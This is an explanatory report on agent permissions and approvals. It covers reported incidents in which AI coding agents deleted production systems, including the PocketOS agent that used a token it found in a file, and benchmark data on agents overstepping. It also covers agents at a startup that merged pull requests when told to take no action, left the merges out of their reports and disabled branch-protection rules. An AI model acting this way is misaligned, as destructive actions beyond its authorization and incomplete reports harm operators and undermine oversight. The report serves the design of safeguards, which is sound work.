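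Adding mechanisms to a system also adds ways for it to fail. Surfing Complexity lists five mechanisms that AWS had added to improve reliability but that combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the rollback record. The last two then kept valid plans from restoring service.

The hardest problem to avoid is half-finished work. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment and starts the application. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses both the deposit and the apartment. A person might have negotiated, or accepted the demand to save the deposit.

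They propose attaching a compensating action to each permission, such as releasing a reserved payment if a later step fails. A compensating action can't undo every step, though. It can't recover a forfeited deposit, for example. For steps that can't be undone, they want the system to show the user what could be lost before it stops, so the user can choose which loss to accept. They also suspect that developers will check less carefully beforehand if undoing is easy and automatic, though nobody has measured this in agents.

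Agents vary in how well they recover when an action is refused. In the 18-task experiment, 42 of the refused cases for each model had a legitimate way forward, such as rereading a changed record. GPT found it in 30 cases and Qwen in 9. In the publishing test, the instructions named a separately approved staging site as a fallback, and after a silent withdrawal the three stronger models used it in 11 of 12 cases. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) also found that rechecking need not block legitimate work. In its scripted tests, live checks stopped all 112 operations whose permission had lapsed, and all 32 legitimate recoveries succeeded.

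How often the executor should recheck permission depends on what a half-finished change leaves behind. If an agent is deleting old logs one customer at a time and the legal department withdraws permission halfway through, stopping saves the remaining records, so the executor should recheck before each deletion. If the agent is installing new code on eight servers, a refusal after the seventh would leave the eighth running the old code, as at Knight Capital on the morning of its accident. In that case the permission should cover the whole installation, and the executor should check it once, before the first server, and have a tested way to return all eight to the old version.

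## Agents with their operators' permissions: Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS

Rechecking a permission just before a change takes effect helps only if someone granted that permission. At Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, agents had the credentials of the people they worked for. Both agents reportedly used them to delete part of a production system, and no second person reviewed either deletion first.

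### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December to a live system that customers use to track their AWS spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running system and its supporting parts. The system was down for 13 hours.

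Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator running them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

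Amazon replied the next day in a post titled, according to GeekWire, "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". The company blamed user error and a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters.

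| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working? | A system for tracking AWS costs | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What did Kiro do? | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description; the use of an AI tool was "a coincidence" |
| Why was it able to? | It had the operator's permissions and needed no second approval | Someone had misconfigured a role |
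| Was there another incident? | Yes, an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

In the December incident, an engineer had more access than the company intended, an AI tool used that access, and no second person had to approve its actions. The two accounts are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about which of these facts to call the cause.

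Amazon's answers about the other, earlier incident are harder to reconcile. It first told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later it denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. Both answers can be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards afterwards but names only two, staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Its wording doesn't make clear whether a colleague must approve each change or only the engineer's access. Reviewing each change would probably have stopped the deletion. But if a colleague only approves production access for an afternoon, an agent could still delete the environment in that time without anyone approving the deletion.

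Kiro also requests authorization before every action by default, and users configure which actions it can take, according to an AWS statement quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. But the requests go to the engineer running the agent, who can turn them off. Even with them on, the same person sets the task and approves every step.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

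PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings, customers and vehicles. Its founder described the loss of its production database a day after it happened in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. According to Crane, events on Friday 24 April 2026 went as follows:

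1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into credentials that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
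4. It sent Railway a single delete request. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

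Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both included a rule against destructive commands the user had not asked for. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation from the record of what it did. The record is better evidence, and it shows that the written rules did not prevent the deletion.

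In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway reports that it later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so his account of three lost months accurately describes the weekend but not the final outcome.

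Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that Railway has no way to limit what a token can do, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup screen did not make the right choice obvious.

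A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS needed this token to manage web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the production system, the token would have had to work there, and even the narrowest kind Abdelwahab describes could probably still have deleted the production volume. These limits only control where a token works. Crane also wanted limits on which operations it can perform, and Clark and Wilson's permission list included both kinds of limit.

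Railway has since changed its API, the interface through which programs send it instructions. Customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion before it takes effect, as they already did for deletions made through Railway's website. The delay gives the people entitled to object time to do so, but anyone with the token can still order a deletion without their approval. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a production database, whose loss customers notice at once, but it might not be enough for an archive of old logs.

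Such a delay would have been valuable in a more recent case. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, months of work were lost and the show can't air. This agent had reportedly been given its access to the server, so keeping stray tokens out of files would not have helped.

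### Why a valid token was enough

When the PocketOS request arrived, Railway's API confirmed that the token was genuine and covered the volume, then deleted the volume. Abdelwahab says the API has always worked this way: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." (A mutation is a request that changes something.) The API handles requests from people, deployment scripts and agents the same way.

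These checks test whether an identity is allowed to make a change. Railway couldn't check whether the change had been approved, because the request contained no evidence of approval, such as a reference to a decision by someone at PocketOS. The role at AWS seems to have left the same gap. It determined what the engineer's identity could do to Cost Explorer, but nobody had to show that a colleague had agreed to a deletion.

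Companies have long tolerated this gap because an employee's permissions are always broader than the task at hand. A database engineer may need to delete a volume twice a year, so she holds that permission all year, and her employer trusts her to use it only when needed. She knows what her colleagues have asked for and can expect trouble if she ignores it.

An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions gets all of them, even for a task that may need only one or two. The company has then given the agent standing authorization for everything the engineer could do, probably without anyone deciding to. Only its instructions still restrain it, and an agent can ignore those, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. Crane concluded that such instructions are advice, and that the tokens and the API must enforce the limits.

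Companies can give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires, instead of its operator's permissions. PocketOS would have had to limit its agent to staging and keep the account-wide token out of any file the agent could read. This is harder for an agent like Kiro, which the engineers apparently wanted to repair a live system. Such repairs require some access to production, and permissions that let an agent replace a broken component often also let it destroy a working one.

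### Whether a person could have done the same

Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct about access, because a role that lets an engineer's agent delete an environment also lets the engineer delete it.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported a very similar loss in a help request, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). Two volumes were attached at the same place, so the database would not start. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one through the API, using the same operation as the PocketOS agent, but deleted the one holding the production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website.

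The customer writes "I deleted" and doesn't mention an AI tool, though one may have been involved. If a person chose the volume, the case counts against part of Railway's explanation. Abdelwahab argues that a human running a command knows why they are running it and knows that staging and production are different. This customer knew why the command was necessary and still deleted the wrong volume.

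Amazon's argument shows that a person could make the same mistake, but not that people make it as often as agents do. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Two incidents would be few if agents made half of all production changes at AWS, but many if they made one in a thousand. A fair comparison would need the number of changes and failures for both agents and people, on work of similar difficulty.

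Agents may also use the same permission in a more dangerous way. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API, which agents mostly use, had no such window at the time. An engineer at PocketOS who came across the token would probably have known, or asked, what it was for, whereas the agent tried it on the chance that it would work.

The argument also counts against the old arrangement, because if any engineer with that role could have deleted the environment alone, the company needed a second approval for people as well as for agents. Amazon seems to have accepted this, since it announced peer review for production access in general, not just for Kiro. Whether the AI was to blame therefore affects how urgently the control is needed more than which control to choose. If agents make more changes than people do, or choose badly more often, a gap that caused trouble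 once in ten years may cause it every month.

### How often agents overstep when nothing stops them

In AuthorizationBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, no access control blocks the forbidden actions, just as none blocked the PocketOS agent. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. An agent that posts the user's sensitive code there and then reports the right fix has completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

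A simulated user is available throughout to answer questions and refuse any forbidden action the agent proposes, but it doesn't volunteer where the limits are. Only 31.8% of runs included a question to the user before the agent finished. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

The overall rate was 19.2%, but configurations ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Both ran at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. The harness had little effect on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A company therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way in a different product.

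Some tasks came in matched pairs that differed in one respect. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Model | Forbidden action does direct harm | Forbidden action does no direct harm | Ordinary pressure | Planted malicious instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 16.8% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3% | 16.8% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.9% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
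| GLM 5.3 | 21.4% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 24.9% |

The comparison between the first two columns matters most for deletions, because an engineer with broad access can be casual about small things as long as she is careful before doing anything dangerous. Of the four models, only Gemini was clearly more restrained when the forbidden action would directly harm safety or privacy. Across all models the rates were 17.9% and 20.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't support relying on an agent to recognize which of its permissions are dangerous.

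One run resembles the token search at PocketOS. The user asked Gemini to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. Gemini listed the running programs, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there, then ran out of steps before finishing. Across the benchmark, the agent both overstepped and failed at the task in 1.5% of runs.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A person who labeled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with 97 of its judgments about whether the agent had overstepped. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it runs overnight. No people attempted the tasks, so the results don't settle Amazon's comparison between agents and humans.

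### Google's rule for what may run

Unlike a permission check, Google's Binary Authorization for Borg allows or blocks a program based on how people reviewed and built it, regardless of who starts it. Borg runs Google's services, including Search, Maps and YouTube. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week.

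Google (2019) presented the control as a defense against insiders, meaning employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the usual path of a change:

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews the change, and the owners of the affected system approve it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the source code into a program. It signs a certificate that lists the source, the build settings and a fingerprint of the result.
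3. An employee responsible for the service asks Borg to start the program under the service's identity.
4. Borg compares the program with the service's policy. By default the code must come from the proper place in Google's shared repository, and any settings supplied at launch must have gone through the same review.
5. If the program complies, Borg gives it the credentials it needs to reach other services. Otherwise it doesn't start.

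The employee in step 3 needs permission to deploy, but step 4 applies even when the person or program making the request is fully entitled to make it. Google writes that this control limits what one person can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has had an account stolen, or has "unintentionally been granted access". According to Amazon, the engineer who was using Kiro was in the last of these situations.

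An agent can't easily loosen the rule, because each service's policy is code and any change to it needs a review. Google also compares running programs with their current policies at least once a day, which catches programs that were compliant when they started but no longer are. Lees and Chuvakin advise companies that copy the system to keep the policy, the signers and the signatures in separate projects, so that no single team controls all three. They also report that Google at first only monitored violations, and its staff spent their time cleaning up problems instead of preventing them. Google now typically blocks violations from the start in new projects.

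### What Google's rule would and would not catch

The rule works well against an agent that writes code and tries to put it straight into production. Borg won't start the unreviewed code, no matter how many permissions the agent has inherited.

The rule would not have prevented Kiro's reported deletion, however, because Borg applies it when a program starts, not when someone removes one that is already running. It could even have made the outage longer. If the agent had deleted the environment and then tried to recreate it with new settings of its own, the rule would have blocked the repair.

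To catch the deletion, a company has to review removals as it does other changes. It can describe each environment in a file, let only one program create or remove environments according to that file, and require a review of every edit to it. An agent trying to delete Cost Explorer's environment would then have to propose removing its entry from the file, and a colleague would see a request to delete a live service.

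At PocketOS, no new program started on the company's servers, so a check at launch would have had nothing to examine. Google's system also lets the owners of a service restrict its data to programs that meet particular review requirements. Under such a restriction, the agent could not have deleted the database with just a token from a file. It would have needed a reviewed program, which a second person would have had to approve. However, the restriction also stops engineers from repairing data quickly by hand, and a company with a single engineer has nobody to do the review.

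The rule does not stop a harmful change that has passed review. If an agent proposes cutting log retention from 90 days to 7 and the owner of the settings file approves, Borg will run the result, because the rule ensures only that the required engineers agreed. The legal department's approval is not required unless someone has made it an owner of that file. The rule also depends on the reviewer being someone other than the author, which is doubtful when an engineer reviews code her own agent wrote.

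Google allows exceptions as well. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or none. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that skips the check, because restoring a broken service may require code that nobody has had time to review. The developer has to give a reason, and Google then records the code and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service.

This emergency flag is the weak point for agents. Companies like to use agents to fix outages, when a reason to skip the check is easiest to find, and an agent can write a convincing one in a second. The security team is notified only after the code has started, which may be too late if the code deletes data. If agents inherit their operators' permissions, the permission to set this flag should be the first one a company removes. An agent can still prepare the emergency fix, and the engineer on duty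 can decide whether to set the flag.

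## Agent-written pull requests: what passing tests shows and who approves

Google's launch rule requires a second person to review each change, in addition to any tests. When agents write and test code within minutes, that review may be the slowest step, so an organization will want to know whether it catches anything the tests miss. The organization also needs to know whether a second person actually reviewed the change, because an agent can submit an approval through a colleague's account.

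### What maintainers rejected after the tests passed

In March 2026, a group that evaluates AI models published an experiment on how often projects would accept agents' code that had passed the tests. The group used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass.

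Four maintainers (the people who decide what a project merges) from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The researchers used those human patches as a baseline because reviewers vary in strictness. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though all had already been merged, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed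 the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons: some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

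The experiment probably makes current agents look worse than they are. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. The researchers think better prompting could fix many of the faults. The sample was also small, with four reviewers from three projects, and the reviewers could not run the projects' usual tests.

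The experiment also measured only part of what a human decision can add. Each task came from a problem the project had already fixed, so someone had already decided that a fix was welcome. The maintainers were mostly validating the patches more thoroughly than the tests had. They had little occasion to say that a patch worked but the project didn't want it, which is the kind of answer the log change in the first section needed.

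### Tests that reject good work and pass bad work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, but its tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

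In the maintainers' experiment, by contrast, the tests wrongly rejected a good patch for only 1 of 27 problems checked. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, and bad tests are more likely among those. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and agents doing the same audit named it in 4.1%. For a company that lets agents deploy whatever passes, tests that check too little are worse than overly strict ones, which mostly waste time.

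Agents also write many tests themselves. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) finds that 80.2% of 86,156 changes agents made to test files contain only weak checks of the result or no explicit ones, though some of these changes may only have adjusted older tests. A test that never checks the result passes whenever the program runs without crashing, so an agent's statement that its own tests pass can be very weak evidence that its code works.

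Human reviewers miss faults too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three gave a smaller speed-up than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen also changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention, on inputs that no test covered. One introduced a search method that failed to find some entries, and another altered the rules for which permissions a user inherits from a group.

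The tests that came with these changes would rarely have shown a reviewer that a change failed to speed up the code. In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could check, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that took the old code about 41 microseconds, so it would have failed only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower. The 30 changes are not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones that altered a test and that they could run. Still, among these changes, a maintainer's merge was weak evidence of the promised speedup.

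Qi and colleagues also give examples of maintainers who caught problems that no test could. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, cut one program's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing part of the work until the program received its first "INIT" command. The maintainer rejected the change because "there is always an INIT", so every session would still do the work. In another project, Copilot added a cache, a store of recently used data, to avoid looking up the same user name repeatedly. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a caching system that could do this. Both maintainers relied on their knowledge of the wider project and did not need to inspect every line.

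### Who approved at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work with agents at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is the technical lead of a team of three. The company was preparing for an audit under SOC 2, a standard for how companies protect customers' data. To demonstrate control over its software, it planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved each change.

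The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 229 had an explicit sign that an agent took part. Another 428 had no such sign but came from Manji's account, through which agents opened nearly everything. Agents therefore contributed to about 84% of the total.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and they all used his GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules that protected the main branch. One session planned the work and carried out merges. Another reviewed the two engineers' pull requests and approved them in Manji's name.

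Manji had kept transcripts of these sessions from mid-September onward, and he matched the commands in them to GitHub's records. The records showed which account had approved a change, and the transcripts showed whether an agent had issued the command.

From 3 October the rule applied without exceptions. A pull request could enter the main version only with a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji checked this independently of GitHub's enforcement, using the records to determine whether each merge had both for the exact version merged, before the merge. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges into the main version met the rule.

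| Whose approval the merge relied on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, mostly through agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Only Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | 57 |
| Only Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

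The last two rows total 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub recorded one person approving another person's change.

Manji can't say how many of the 71 approvals were his own decisions, because he kept no record. Sometimes he made the decision and a session passed it on, and sometimes he left the decision to a session with instructions to review critically. Some of the 71 may therefore be good human decisions.

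The other 192 are uncertain as well. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to post them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't measure how often this happened.

More than half of the agents' approvals through Manji's account used a script that approved a change only if all its tests had passed. An AI session reviewed the code first. Where Manji had left the decision to that session, he had in effect given standing authorization for any change that satisfied an AI reviewer and passed the tests. GitHub records these as individual approvals by Manji, the technical lead.

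### What the agents did with the lead's account

The account that let agents approve changes also let them switch off the approval rule. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session reversed that change, and nine pull requests were merged before it was restored. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji found 18 merges between 28 September and 2 October that lacked a valid approval, four of which also lacked a passing test. An emergency that the team had declared for security repairs covered most of that period, and the team approved 14 of the 18 merges afterwards.

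The emergency also exposed a fault in the merge script, which was the only remaining check while the rule was off. The script read GitHub's combined status instead of the result of the required test, and recorded four merges as passing when three had failed and the fourth had not yet been tested.

Written instructions did not restrain the agents either. In August Manji started an agent for research and told it to take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, so he learned of them from a routine query. He later wrote down 45 corrections as permanent rules for his agents, but software fully enforced only three of them.

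On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Each built on the one below it, and the agent merged them from the top down. Each merge changed the next pull request, so for six of them the engineer's approval no longer matched the version that the agent merged. Tests on those six versions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. GitHub allowed this because the rule requiring approval and a test run covered only the main and production branches, as the team intended. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then received the fresh approval and new test run it needed to enter the main branch.

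Manji's evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from one small company and covers only two weeks under the full rule. He directed the agents, managed the two engineers who answered his questions, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. No auditor has examined the records. His figures can't show how common such approvals are elsewhere, though any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap.

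### How public projects review agents' work

Public pull requests show who commented, approved and merged, but not the transcripts behind them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had comments only from agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

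That figure may overstate how much people neglect agents' work, because within the same projects they visibly took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. However, about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work.

Qi and colleagues looked at formal approvals in five projects that receive many pull requests from both agents and people. Nearly all the agent-written ones came from Devin, an agent with its own GitHub account. The projects controlled the agent more tightly than their own staff. They merged approved changes at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people, but without an approval they merged only 12% of the agents' changes, compared with 61% of the human ones. People merged most of those human changes themselves, which an author with merge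 permission can do if the project doesn't require approval.

Maintainers did not always judge agent and human pull requests by the same standard. At crewAI, one of the five projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines, saying they duplicated some results. Two minutes later a maintainer's account posted a comment that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The content was identical, so something else must have made the difference, perhaps trust in the author or who was paying attention that day.

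Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, seem to find the opposite. In 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests, the account that opened the request also merged it, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones. About two-thirds of the agent-written pull requests in the study came from OpenAI's Codex, which works through its operator's account. An operator with permission to merge can therefore merge the agent's change without anyone else's involvement. Devin has a separate account, and someone else usually merges its pull requests.

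### Why the samples disagree

The type of account is one reason these results vary. Another is that researchers can only study the agents they can detect. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) distinguishes pull requests that disclose an agent's involvement from "silent" ones that don't. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent ones and 78.9% of the human ones, but within the same project, the merge rate for silent ones was 4 percentage points lower. Silent pull requests are apparently more common in projects that merge nearly everything. A dataset that relies on visible signs of an agent will miss silent pull requests or count them as human.

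Review habits have also changed quickly. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed pull requests in 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human changes. Most of the data in Duma and colleagues' source collection dates from 2025, as it does in several related studies, so it may describe a brief early period of carelessness.

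Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review, averaged over projects:

| People who took part | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' changes get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on how the second row is counted. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is a separate reviewer, and 40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 18.7 + 29.3 = 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking her own work, and the agents' share falls to 4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4%.

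The second reading is usually better for authorization. The person who started the agent chose the goal, and she may overlook the same thing when reading the result that she overlooked when writing the request. So the engineer in the log example would probably have approved the deletion.

### What a bot's merge reveals, and what a person's doesn't

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools and found only 54 that a bot account had merged. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot may only have carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the log would look the same whether a person had set up automatic merging for anything that passed the tests, a person had waived the usual rules, or an agent had decided alone.

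Chung and Hassan conclude that people hold nearly all the authority to merge. They classified an account as human unless GitHub marked it as a bot or its name suggested one. By that method, all 317 merges through Manji's account after 28 September would count as human, although agents issued the command for at least 262 of them. The method can also miss a person's decision when the merge goes through a bot account. Counting an agent's merge as human is the more dangerous error for an organization that relies on approvals, because it looks as if a person made a decision when none did.

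Even when a person approved a pull request, the log doesn't show how carefully she reviewed it. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review leave the same record. Counting comments doesn't solve this, because a maintainer may study a change closely and approve it without writing anything, which Duma and colleagues would count as no review. On 162 of 283 agent-written pull requests in the crewAI project, the only comment from anyone but the author was AI-generated and posted from the maintainer's account.

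Time is also a poor measure of how well someone reviewed a pull request. An engineer at Bashi approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with several hundred characters of written review. An agent may have drafted those reviews over the previous hour, and the records don't show whether the engineer checked them well or badly.

### GitHub's rule on approving your own agent's work

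GitHub treats the person who requests a pull request from its own agent, Copilot, as an interested party. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, the requester's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request. In 2025, the rule was stricter in form, and GitHub didn't let the requester approve it at all.

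GitHub's rule enforces separation of duty by treating the agent and the person who directs it as one party and requiring someone else to approve the change. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so without the rule an engineer could assign it a task, approve the result, and merge it. The record would show two parties even though one person had made the whole change. IBM's control on conflicting permissions failed in a similar way when managers gave an employee a second account.

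Even under this rule, the requester's review is useful validation, because she often knows best whether Copilot did what she asked. But she can't provide a second opinion on whether the company should have asked for the change.

The rule applies only where a project requires approvals, and only to an agent whose requester GitHub can identify. If an engineer runs Claude Code through her own account, GitHub attributes the agent's actions to her. She still can't supply the outside approval for her own pull request, but her agent can approve a colleague's, as Manji's did. GitHub also lets projects count approvals from Copilot's AI reviewer, although GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says this is off by default.

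### When an approval is an independent decision

A GitHub approval records an account, a version of the code, a state such as "approved", and a time. It is good evidence of which version was approved, so Manji could use it to find the six outdated approvals. For the approval to be an independent decision, the approver must also be a person who did not direct the work, could have refused, and considered something beyond what the agent supplied.

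GitHub can also fail to record the conditions a reviewer attaches to an approval. On 16 October one of Bashi's engineers looked closely at two agent-built changes and approved them on the condition that someone first fix a figure that users might wrongly take as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji recommends that reviewers whose approval depends on a fix request changes instead, which keeps the merge blocked.

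He also recommends giving agents their own accounts. Separate accounts aren't enough by themselves, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests includes the permission to review them. A project can therefore list only people as code owners (the reviewers responsible for particular files) and require an approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, but they couldn't satisfy the rule as long as only people could change the list or the settings. When Manji finished the paper, his agents were still using his account.

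With such a setup, an organization would know that a person gave the approval but not what the person had considered. Both of Bashi's engineers said their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a test five times on an agent-built change and saw it fail three times, although the official run had passed. Both engineers found little use in reviews that only repeated what the automated tests had already shown.

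An organization can ask for that outside evidence on the approval form. For the log change, the form could require the approver to name any contract or investigation that relies on the older records, and others could then check the answer.

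## AI reviewers as approvers

At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through a person's account, so GitHub recorded the approvals as human. Since September 2026, GitHub has allowed projects to let an AI reviewer approve changes in its own name, and a few teams no longer require a person to read the code. Some of these teams argue that human review is too slow, while others point to evidence that people approve requests carelessly.

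### Teams that let AI approve code

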